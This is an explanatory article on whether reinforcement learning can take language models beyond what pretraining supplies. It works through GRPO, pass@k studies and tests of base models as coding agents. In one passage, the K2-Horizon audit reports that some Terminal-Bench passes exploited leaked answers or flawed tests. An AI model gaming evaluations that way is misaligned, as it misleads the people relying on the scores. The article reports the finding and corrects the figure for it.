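# Agentic skills and long tasks as evidence against a pretraining ceiling

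## Training stages, agents and the claim that pretraining sets a ceiling

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers train it in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Later stages usually include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about what RL contributes. Some think it only makes a model more reliable at things the pretrained model could already do occasionally, which would mean that pretraining sets a ceiling on what later training can achieve.

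People most readily cite agents as evidence against a pretraining ceiling. Agents are models that work in a loop with a computer, running commands, searching the web or clicking through a desktop, often over dozens of steps. They argue that because models do this badly or not at all right after pretraining but well by the end of training, a later stage must have added a new ability. Whether this follows depends on what each stage trains on and what researchers measured when they reported a ceiling.

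### The stages in order

Few developers publish the whole sequence of training stages. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence did in *K2-Horizon* (2026), and its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, is a convenient example.

Pretraining ran on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. At each position the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the update raises the probability of the token that came next in the text. Nobody grades the model's own writing at this stage. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

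Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. The K2 Team continued for another 1.9 trillion tokens, lengthened the sequences from 32,000 tokens to 512,000, and shifted the mix towards long documents, reasoning, code, instruction following and recorded agent sessions. The term is recent and loosely defined. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) offers only a working definition of it as an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, on more specialised data. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail a midtraining mixture built at NVIDIA for coding agents. About 41% of it is code changes from GitHub with the discussions around them, 20% is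 whole repositories, and 10% is agent sessions. On the agent sessions, they train the model to predict only the agent's turns, because also training on the computer's replies made later results worse.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is still next-token prediction, but on demonstrations of the behaviour the developer wants. For agents, the demonstrations are mostly recorded sessions. *ZGCM-1* (2026), for example, used sessions of web research, software engineering and terminal work. Singhal and colleagues note that SFT data is mostly synthetic, which usually means another model produced it.

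RL differs from the other stages because the model generates its own training data and learns from a score instead of imitating text. The K2 Team trained five copies of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. Each copy acted in a sandbox, with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights and finished with a round of SFT, so the order of the last stages can vary.

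The starting model for an RL run has often already been through midtraining or SFT, but papers still tend to call it the "base model." In such cases, comparing the model before and after RL shows what RL added, but not which of the starting model's abilities came from pretraining.

### One group of attempts under GRPO

Where a program can check the answer, developers speak of RL with verifiable rewards. A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, each attempt i gets a reward r_i, and GRPO converts the rewards into "advantages":

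A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model tries one mathematics problem eight times, and the checker gives 1 to two attempts and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones. Every token gets the advantage of its whole attempt, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected. One further term limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and another penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Groups of attempts tend to be large (the DeepSeekMath run used 64 per question) since, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage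 depends entirely on comparing an attempt with others on the same prompt.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives the update no direction. The simplest reason to expect a ceiling is that the model has to succeed by chance at least once before this kind of training can reinforce the success.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. The harness gives the model the task and the history so far, and the model replies with an action. The environment, which may be a shell, a code repository, a search engine or a desktop, carries out the action and returns an observation, which the harness adds to the history before calling the model again. One action and its observation make a turn, and the full record of an attempt is a trajectory. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of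 LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses s_t for the state (the task plus everything that has happened), a_t for the action, and o_t = env(s_t, a_t) for the observation.

An agent might be asked to fix a failing test in a small Python project. It runs the test suite and gets an error trace that points to a function for parsing dates. It opens the file, finds that the code reads the day before the month, edits the line and runs the tests again. The original test now passes, but another test that relied on the old order fails. The agent searches the repository for other code that calls the function, corrects one of the calls and reruns the suite, which passes. A verifier then runs the tests one last time and returns a reward of 1. In agentic RL, each attempt is a whole trajectory like this one, and that single reward may be the only feedback on all seven of the agent's actions.

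A mathematics question in the usual format has none of this structure. The prompt holds all the information, the model writes one response, however long, and a checker looks at the final answer. The agent has to fetch information that its prompt lacks, and what it should fetch next depends on what came back. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the nationality of a film's director. One search can turn up the director's name, but the second search needs that name as its input, and any number of fresh attempts with one search each will not supply it. (A model might of course remember the answer, or guess it; with nationalities that is not so improbable.)

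### Pass@k and the study behind the ceiling claim

Researchers test whether a model can solve a problem at all, rather than whether it usually does, by letting it try many times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher than accuracy on a single attempt. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

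Making exactly k attempts and noting whether any succeeded gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 such sets, of which C(8, 5) = 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to plug the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased; on average it comes out too low. The figure for a benchmark is the mean over its problems.

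*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the ceiling claim prominent. It compared models before and after RL using pass@k, and received a Best Paper Runner-up Award at NeurIPS.

For mathematics, they mostly used base models in the strict sense: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version trained with GRPO, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 AIME competition. They ran similar comparisons on programming problems and on mathematics with images, but there RL started from models that were already fine-tuned, so those results are evidence about the starting model and only indirectly about pretraining. The largest k was typically 128, 256 or 1,024.

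With one sample per problem (k = 1), the RL-trained model is ahead, often by a wide margin. The base model catches up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples and then usually pulls ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model leads by about 9 points at k = 128. In one of the paper's own GRPO runs, 450 training steps raised pass@1 on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained counterpart solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

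A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes. On GSM8K, it had correctly answered 25 very hard questions, and for 24 of them at least one chain of reasoning was sound. They also measured the probability the base model assigns to the RL-trained model's responses, and found that these were among the responses the base model already tends to produce. That check covered only two problems, so most of the evidence comes from the sampling curves.

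They conclude that current RL makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently, adds no fundamentally new reasoning patterns, and often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the reasoning of a stronger one, raised the whole curve in their tests. Some of the paper's wording is stronger than its tables support. On MATH500, all six RL algorithms they tried ended slightly above the base model at k = 256 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), though these differences are weak evidence because the scores were already close to the maximum.

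In the Q&A on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the researchers say they do not claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base, and they leave open that larger models and more training data could change the result. They think it depends on how likely the base model is to produce the right answer. If it does so once in ten thousand or a hundred thousand tries, RL may find the answer given millions of samples; at one in ten billion, it almost certainly will not. They also revisit four AIME problems that the developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another RL-trained model, had reported as out of reach for its starting model after 64 samples. The starting model solved three of them within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120. Failure over a modest number of samples is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot solve a problem,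 but the example also shows how far a defender of the ceiling can raise the number of attempts allowed to the base model.

In all of these experiments, the model read a prompt and wrote a single response, without interacting with an environment. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and name multi-turn interaction as one way RL might get past the limit.

### Why agents looked like a different case

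Yue and colleagues suspect that pretraining sets a ceiling because the space of possible texts is so vast that RL samples, and so reinforces, only what the pretrained model already makes probable. In mathematics, worked solutions are plentiful, so RL has many useful patterns to reinforce. Pretraining seems to provide far less material for agents. Its corpora usually contain almost no agent interactions, as Singhal and colleagues observe, and the usual training sequence of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens is too short for a whole repository or a long session. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that even for midtraining, suitable trajectories were scarce and concentrated in a limited set of tasks and environments.

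Yet models that have been through the full training pipeline complete long tasks. The released K2-Horizon model passes 70.2% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and takes about 25 turns per attempt. The K2 Team's audit found that some passes exploited leaked answers or flawed tests; without those, the figure is 66.9%. If the pretraining data held hardly any examples of such work, RL seems to have taught the models to do it.

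The K2 Team's intermediate checkpoints support only part of that. The model already scored 37.8% at the end of midtraining, which had included agent sessions. RL raised the score to 46.1%, and the final SFT added the other 24 points. Training on recorded sessions, many of them generated by other models, resembles the distillation that Yue and colleagues found could extend what a model can do, so gains from it are compatible with a pretraining ceiling.

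The premise about pretraining data is also becoming outdated. *No Second Run* (2026) reports 134 billion tokens of agentic data prepared for pretraining. Most of it comes from 1.1 million trajectories that open-weight models generated, at roughly 91,000 tokens each. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without such data, after giving both the same short fine-tuning and then RL. The model pretrained with agentic data trained more stably and reached a higher level. The ceiling claim would predict this result, but so would the weaker claim that RL needs a few early successes to build on.

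## What it would mean to exceed the ceiling

People who say that RL cannot take a model beyond its pretraining may mean one of three things. On the strict reading, RL cannot produce an output that had zero probability under the starting model. On the effective-support reading, it cannot produce a solution that nobody would have found by sampling the starting model a feasible number of times. On the practical-skill reading, it cannot produce a skill unless the starting model was already close to having it. Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily count against the other two, and some of the disagreement about RL seems to come from failing to distinguish them.

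### Zero probability

A model's support, for a given prompt, is the set of outputs it produces with probability above zero. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, restate a theorem about it that they take from Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*. If q is the starting model's distribution over outputs and π_θ is the distribution after RL, then

supp(π_θ) ⊆ supp(q)

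So if q gives a correct solution zero probability, RL will never discover it, because an output that cannot occur cannot earn a reward.

To refute the strict reading, someone would have to find an output with zero probability before RL and positive probability after it. With an ordinary language model there is no such output to find. The model computes a score z_i for every token and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has some probability, and so does every finite sequence of tokens. Wu and colleagues make this point themselves. A network with random weights "supports" the correct fix to any bug in this sense, so the theorem is true but rules out nothing of interest. (Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens do create real zeros, but RL can change the scores that decide which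 tokens those are.)

Wu and colleagues also analyse an idealised case in which RL treats each question separately and changes the starting distribution only as much as it must to reach a given success rate. In that case, RL multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, 9% by a common method and 1% by a rare one. Training that lifts the total to 50% multiplies both by five, giving 45% and 5%. A real network shares its weights across questions, so learning from a success on one problem can raise the probability of a solution to another problem that the model has never solved. This transfer between problems, which the idealised case leaves out, is the most obvious way for RL to get past a ceiling.

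### Solutions that are too rare to find

Under the effective-support reading, the ceiling excludes successes that are too rare to turn up, even if they are possible. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks whether successful attempts are probable enough to be found within a feasible budget of sampling and exploration. The answer depends on the sampling settings and available compute, and no finite number of samples can distinguish a zero probability from a very small one.

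If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is small, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts. That is 69 attempts for a solution with p = 0.01 and about 693,000 for one with p = 0.000001.

The same arithmetic limits what a run of failures can prove. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 failures without a success show only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. If p were that high, RL that draws 64 attempts per visit to a problem, as the DeepSeekMath run did, would still find a success about once every 43 visits. A convincing counterexample would be a problem that the trained model solves reliably but the starting model never solves, over at least as many attempts as training could have made on it.

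How probable the starting model makes a good solution also affects what later training can do. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with a "coverage profile". Let π be a reference distribution over responses and π̂ the pretrained model. Then

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

where x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from π. This is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the reference does, so a low value is good. If the reference writes a particular bug fix with probability 0.2 and the model writes it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 200. The model misses that fix at N = 100 and covers it at N = 1,000.

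They prove that Best-of-N, which draws about N responses and keeps the best, falls short of a reference that does the task well by an amount on the order of Cov_N. Good coverage is in that sense necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N. They write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for GRPO and similar methods, so the theory does not establish a ceiling on RL. The theory also assumes that good responses to the task appear reasonably often in the pretraining data, which is doubtful for agents because ordinary pretraining corpora contain so few agent sessions.

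### Evidence from text-only reasoning

One recent comparison supports the effective-support reading even with only eight attempts per problem. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released RL models with their starting models, which already reasoned at length. Yang counted a problem as beyond the starting model if that model completed eight attempts and got every one wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to accuracy on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang resampled them or read the solutions. The eight-attempt standard is easy for RL to beat, since a starting model that succeeds one time in twenty will usually fail all eight.

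The developers of ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that the ceiling appears only in domains that a model's earlier training had covered well. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning and gave it an unusually long run of GRPO. To keep it exploring, they periodically reset the reference copy that the drift penalty uses. Wu and colleagues, four of whom are also authors of the ProRL paper, then sampled both models up to 16,384 times per question. Four of the puzzle types show how differently the comparison can turn out:

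| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Larger k | Starting model at that k | ProRL at that k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Boxnet (planning) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On graph colouring, RL seems to have created a new ability only when the starting model gets fewer than a few thousand attempts. Boxnet is harder to reconcile with a ceiling, because ProRL's lead over the starting model is wider at 16,384 attempts than at one. Wu and colleagues repaired malformed answers before grading them, so formatting probably does not explain the gap. Prolonged RL did reach some solutions that the starting model had missed in thousands of attempts. But across all their benchmarks, the second version of ProRL solved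 48 questions that the starting model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the starting model had.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) studies base models in the strict sense. It pretrains a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and applies GRPO directly to checkpoints saved along the way. The reward depended only on the final answer, so RL never showed the model a worked solution. At 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL matched the usual SFT followed by RL. Direct RL also raised pass@32, whereas RL after SFT slightly lowered it. The paper concludes that the narrowing others report comes from the SFT stage.

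That cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also started RL from base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the base model overtake the RL model at large k. The largest k that Bansal and colleagues report is 32, and a solution with p = 0.01 turns up within 32 attempts only about 28% of the time. Their result shows that RL can help very early in pretraining, but it is weak evidence about solutions that are truly rare. RL was also less reliable than the reported figures suggest, because they leave out some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens that failed to improve. Direct RL compared less well with SFT on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy pretraining data increased the gain from RL on those problems, but quadrupling the model's size did not, which is roughly what one would expect if coverage matters most.

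*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper counterexample. Sun and colleagues built programming puzzles from an old Flash game, in a syntax they had invented, so that no pretraining corpus could contain solutions. Their starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already tuned to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below roughly one in 4,000. Ordinary GRPO didn't improve the model, as one would expect when every attempt in a group scores zero. Sun and colleagues then trained first with partial credit for each test case a program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps, after which its success rate rose abruptly and ended near 100%.

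GRPO with the ordinary reward failed on these puzzles, so the solutions were out of reach for that method at that budget, and a better reward brought them within reach. A defender of the ceiling can reply that the starting model must already have written programs that passed some of the tests. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that changing the training data was enough for training to make progress, without changing the RL algorithm. The solutions RL can reach therefore depend on the reward and the choice of problems as well as on the starting model.

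Both sets of findings may hold for the tasks tested. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the RL problems were at the edge of what the model could do. There was little left to gain at large k on tasks the model already knew, and RL had too few successes to learn from on tasks far beyond its ability. Pretraining plausibly has not covered agentic work heavily, but whether the problems are at the right difficulty depends on what the starting model can already do in an environment.

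### A competence the model nearly had

The practical-skill reading is the hardest to test because it depends on what "nearly" means. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to locate the difference between a base model and its RL-trained version token by token. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone got 10.0% of attempts right, the RL model 19.3%, and the combination 18.4%, or about nine tenths of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain on its own.

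A share of tokens is a poor measure of how close a model is to a skill, so the 96% figure does not mean that the base model had 96% of the skill. Each inserted token changes what the base model writes afterwards, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. When Zhang and colleagues kept the opening word but inserted the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. The missing decisions were few, but the base model did not make them even when it always took its top choice.

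Qu proposes a more useful test: split a task into primitives (component skills) and check each one separately, giving the model whatever intermediate results it needs. For an agent, one could supply an error trace and ask which file to open, or supply the file and ask for the edit. If the starting model can do every primitive but never completes the whole task, and RL then enables it to, that would count against the effective-support reading. Someone who holds the practical-skill reading could still say that the model already had the component skills. Refuting that reading would require a case where the starting model fails at a necessary primitive even with help, and RL alone supplies it. Qu expects RL on final outcomes to struggle there. A failed probe is also not conclusive, since the prompt or the researcher's division of the task may be at fault.

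### The argument from agents, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for agents as counter-evidence needs six premises:

1. Starting models lack the skills, even with a suitable harness and prompt.
2. Trained models have them.
3. RL supplied the difference, as opposed to access to tools or demonstrations in midtraining and SFT.
4. The gain lies outside the starting model's effective support.
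5. The gain is more than a lower rate of slips, and more than a recombination of skills the starting model already had.
6. Progress in frontier systems reflects the same kind of gain that researchers find in the smaller models they can study.

The third premise has to exclude tools because, as Lin and Xu argue, a tool can let a model reach solutions it otherwise could not. It has to exclude demonstrations because Yue and colleagues already accept that learning from a stronger model can raise the ceiling. If RL only amplifies what the starting model learned from agent sessions in midtraining, then RL has a ceiling that pretraining did not set.

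The fourth premise is enough to refute the effective-support reading for the model in question, whatever the mechanism. Someone who holds the practical-skill reading can still reply that RL only made each step more reliable or combined existing skills. The fifth premise is meant to rule out that reply.

For agents, "outside effective support" also needs a stated sampling budget. Zhai and colleagues define capability expansion as solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve at any sampling budget. No softmax model can literally meet this definition, because softmax gives every solution a nonzero probability. Their experiments allowed 64 attempts. Much larger budgets soon become impractical because agent trajectories are long. At the roughly 91,000 tokens per trajectory reported in *No Second Run*, the 693,000 attempts needed for an even chance of finding a one-in-a-million solution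 would use about 63 billion tokens on a single task. A solution could therefore be too improbable to fall within an agent's effective support, even though an equally improbable solution to a short mathematics problem would be well within it.

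## What models can do as agents before agent training

The argument from agents assumes that models lack agentic skills before later training. Developers rarely test this assumption directly on base models. Singhal and colleagues consider agent benchmarks unreliable before post-training, and Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) write in *APTBench* that running base models on whole agent tasks is infeasible.

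In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested six checkpoints that developers had released as base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software repositories. Each model got a harness and the task statement, with no earlier steps to imitate. Five of the six solved nothing, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose finished version solves 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base, solved 20.2%, but three of the other five overtake it after post-training, so these scores are almost no help to a developer choosing a base model.

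Yu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen checkpoint was familiar with the format of agent sessions rather than unusually good at coding. If so, the checkpoint may not strictly be a base model. Qin and colleagues count every stage before post-training as pretraining, and note that some of the "base" models they tested had already received agent-oriented training.

The zero scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Yu and colleagues write that pass@k is typically zero for base models even at very large k, but they report scores only for single attempts. A model that fails one attempt at each of 500 tasks could still have an average success rate of up to about 0.6%. If it succeeded at that rate on every task, it would solve about a third of them within 64 attempts each.

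### Format, persistence and know-how

A model can score zero for at least three reasons. It may write actions in a form the harness can't run. It may write valid actions but give up early or repeat something that has already failed. Or it may not know how to find and fix the bug. Training that only corrects the format teaches the model very little about software, so gains from agent training are evidence against a pretraining ceiling only if some of the failures were of the other two kinds.

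Base models often make format errors because they continue documents, and the record of an agent session contains the user's messages and the computer's replies as well as the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues turned sessions into plain transcripts, ended each with a label marking the start of a tool call, and let the base model continue. With one checkpoint, 47.9% of the continuations were prose instead of an action, and more than half of those contained an invented reply from the computer or the user. Adding an instruction to make exactly one edit did not solve the problem, and most of the outputs that still failed just repeated the instruction.

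Supplying the opening of the action worked better. In a trial on eight partly completed tasks, giving the model the first three characters (a bracket, a brace and a quotation mark) raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the repository from 10% to 27%. Three punctuation marks cannot teach a model to program, so the model could already write many of those edits, though not necessarily correct ones. Even with 50% of actions usable, most long attempts would fail. If one malformed action ended an attempt, the model would get through ten turns about once in a thousand tries.

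Yu and colleagues tested whether the base models knew how to do the work by starting them partway through a task. They took successful sessions by frontier models and looked for the "decisive step", the first one after which the accumulated changes passed the tests. They restored the repository to its state just before that step, showed the base model the session up to that point, and let it continue for at most three steps. A task counted as solved if any of 32 tries passed.

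| Model family | Base model alone, 1 attempt | Base model from the decisive step, 32 attempts | Finished model alone, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0% | 83.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 63.3% | 69.2% |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0% | 58.2% | 60.5% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0% | 35.7% | 38.8% |

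The last two columns measure different things, although they look alike. The decisive-step test used 98 selected starting points and allowed 32 tries. By each starting point, a frontier model had already read the code and found the fault, and it may have written most of the fix. The transcript usually contained examples of valid actions, and it ended with a notice that the investigation was over and a request for an edit. The results show that these base models can often write the edit that completes a fix, but not that they could have diagnosed the bug.

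Some of the skill may also come from memory, because the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified are public and pretraining may have included the real fixes. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks written from scratch, the ten base models in the full comparison solved an average of 22.4% of tasks from the decisive step, and Nemotron Nano solved only 2.5%. The models were also weak at recognising a correct edit. Given four candidates, one of which passed the tests, they chose correctly 41% of the time on DeepSWE and 50% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 25% for guessing.

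There is much less evidence about persistence, and the decisive-step test mostly removes the need for it. Yu and colleagues noticed that base models tended to keep exploring or to write a script that reproduced the bug when they weren't instructed to make an edit. However, the Qwen checkpoint completed a fifth of its tasks from start to finish.

Post-trained models can also lack persistence. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study by the evaluation organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classified failed attempts by two post-trained OpenAI models. Of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating actions that had already failed and 8 from abandoning the task too soon. For o1, a later model trained to reason at length, 2 of 32 failures came from repetition and 16 from early abandonment. The comparison is rough because o1 solved more of the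 tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

### How METR scored GPT-2 and GPT-3

Kwa and colleagues chart the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The chart begins with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, so a reader might take its first points as measurements of base models working as agents.

Kwa and colleagues could not run GPT-2 as an agent because its context was too short for the harness, so they assigned it a score of zero on all the longer tasks. GPT-3 was no longer available, so they used davinci-002 in its place and ran it in the same basic harness as the GPT-4 models. It also scored zero on the longer tasks. This is another direct test of a base model, but it doesn't show whether the model failed because it couldn't follow the format or because it didn't know how to do the tasks.

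The scores above zero come from 66 single-step questions that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the model must pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. The models saw a few worked examples first, and on some questions a random guess had a one-in-four chance of being right. GPT-2's two-second horizon therefore means that it could answer some very short questions about software work. The rise from there to later models reflects both growth in knowledge and the arrival of models that could operate a harness.

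### Substitutes for running the agent

Developers have to choose a base model before they pay for post-training, so they use tests that only require it to predict or complete text. One is to measure how well the model predicts code that it has not seen. Researchers often report this as perplexity, but perplexity per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Bits per byte (BPB) avoids the problem:

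BPB = −Σ_j log₂ p(t_j | t_1, …, t_{j−1}) / (number of bytes in the text)

Here t_j is the j-th token, and a lower value means better prediction. Singhal and colleagues apply the measure to whole repositories kept out of training. Yu and colleagues apply it to the decisive action in a frontier model's session, ignoring the surrounding formatting.

BPB bears on effective support because it determines how likely a model is to write an exact text of a given length. At 0.1 bits per byte, a 300-byte action has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. But many different edits can fix the same bug, so the probability of one reference solution can badly understate the chance of solving the task. The Qwen checkpoint averaged 0.092 bits per byte on decisive actions from SWE-bench Pro, another set of repository tasks, yet it produced a working continuation within 32 tries in 46.9% of cases.

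LoCoDiff tests whether a model can keep track of changes. The model gets a file's full git history (the record of every edit) and must reproduce the file's final contents exactly. Singhal and colleagues found that their 30-billion-parameter Nemotron base model reproduced none of the 198 files. A short midtraining run of 10 billion tokens, half of them code edits and file histories, raised this to 29.8%. A run of the same length without that data reached 1.3%. The full 500-billion-token midtraining mixture, only 3% of which was such data, reached 26.8%. LoCoDiff scores thus depend heavily on how much training data resembles the test, which makes them a poor guide to general agentic skill.

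APTBench, a benchmark by Qin and colleagues, turns successful agent sessions and related material into questions. A model might be given the first steps of a bug fix and have to choose the next plan from a list or write the next command. Most questions come with three worked examples that show the answer format. Even so, the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 base model scored 0.00% at writing the next command in a bug fix, while the much smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 26.97%. This looks more like a failure to follow the format than a lack of knowledge. Average scores on the software questions ranged from about 23% for Llama3.2-3B to 53% for Kimi K2.

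These averages agree fairly well with how the finished models rank on SWE-bench Verified, but Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the questions with automated review and judged that 43% had either the wrong answer marked as correct or more than one right answer. Among questions about handling errors, the share was 90%. They were promoting a rival test, and automated audits also make mistakes. When they ran APTBench on ten base models, the software scores still had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the finished models' results, where 1 would mean an identical order. So a test can predict which model will become the better agent even if it doesn't cleanly measure the skill it is meant to test.

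Researchers at NVIDIA reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether such proxies work. Singhal and colleagues tracked LoCoDiff, repository BPB, decisive-action BPB and RepoBench, a test of code completion across files. All four improved with midtraining, but none followed post-training results closely enough to guide decisions about the training data, so they compared short, identical SFT runs instead. Yu and colleagues, however, report a rank correlation of 0.96 between decisive-action BPB and post-trained performance across their ten models.

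Both papers can be right. The finished versions of Yu and colleagues' models score from 38.8% to 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so even a fairly crude measure could put them roughly in order. Singhal and colleagues wanted to distinguish variants of one model that often differed by only a few points, and they ran each comparison only once.

The correlation across models suggests that later training builds on differences that exist beforehand, but it would also arise if the developers with the best pretraining had the best post-training too. To check this, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models the same SFT, and the models kept their order. This is a sensible control, but three models are very few, and keeping their order does not imply that pretraining sets an upper limit.

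### Where RL runs start

If base models cannot operate a harness, it makes sense to start agentic RL from a later checkpoint. It also means experiments on agents rarely test the pretraining ceiling as directly as some of the mathematics studies do.

| Study | Model at the start of RL | Training it had already had |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues (mathematics) | Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 base models | Pretraining |
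| Bansal and colleagues | 1-billion-parameter model | Part of pretraining |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Pretraining and instruction tuning |
| K2 Team | K2-Horizon, 375 billion parameters | Pretraining, and midtraining that included agent sessions |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | Two models, one pretrained with agentic data | Pretraining and a short fine-tuning |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30 billion parameters | Pretraining and 100 billion tokens of SFT focused on agents; midtraining in one of two runs |

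Starting RL from an SFT checkpoint can make RL look less able to add new abilities. SFT on another model's sessions teaches the model the right format and probably some of the skills the tasks require, which leaves less for RL to add. If repeated sampling then shows that the RL-trained model solves no tasks the SFT checkpoint couldn't, the ceiling is that of the SFT checkpoint, not of the pretrained model.

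The choice of training problems can have the same effect. For their short RL run, Singhal and colleagues kept only problems that the starting models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This suits GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, but it removes the problems on which RL could most clearly exceed its starting point.

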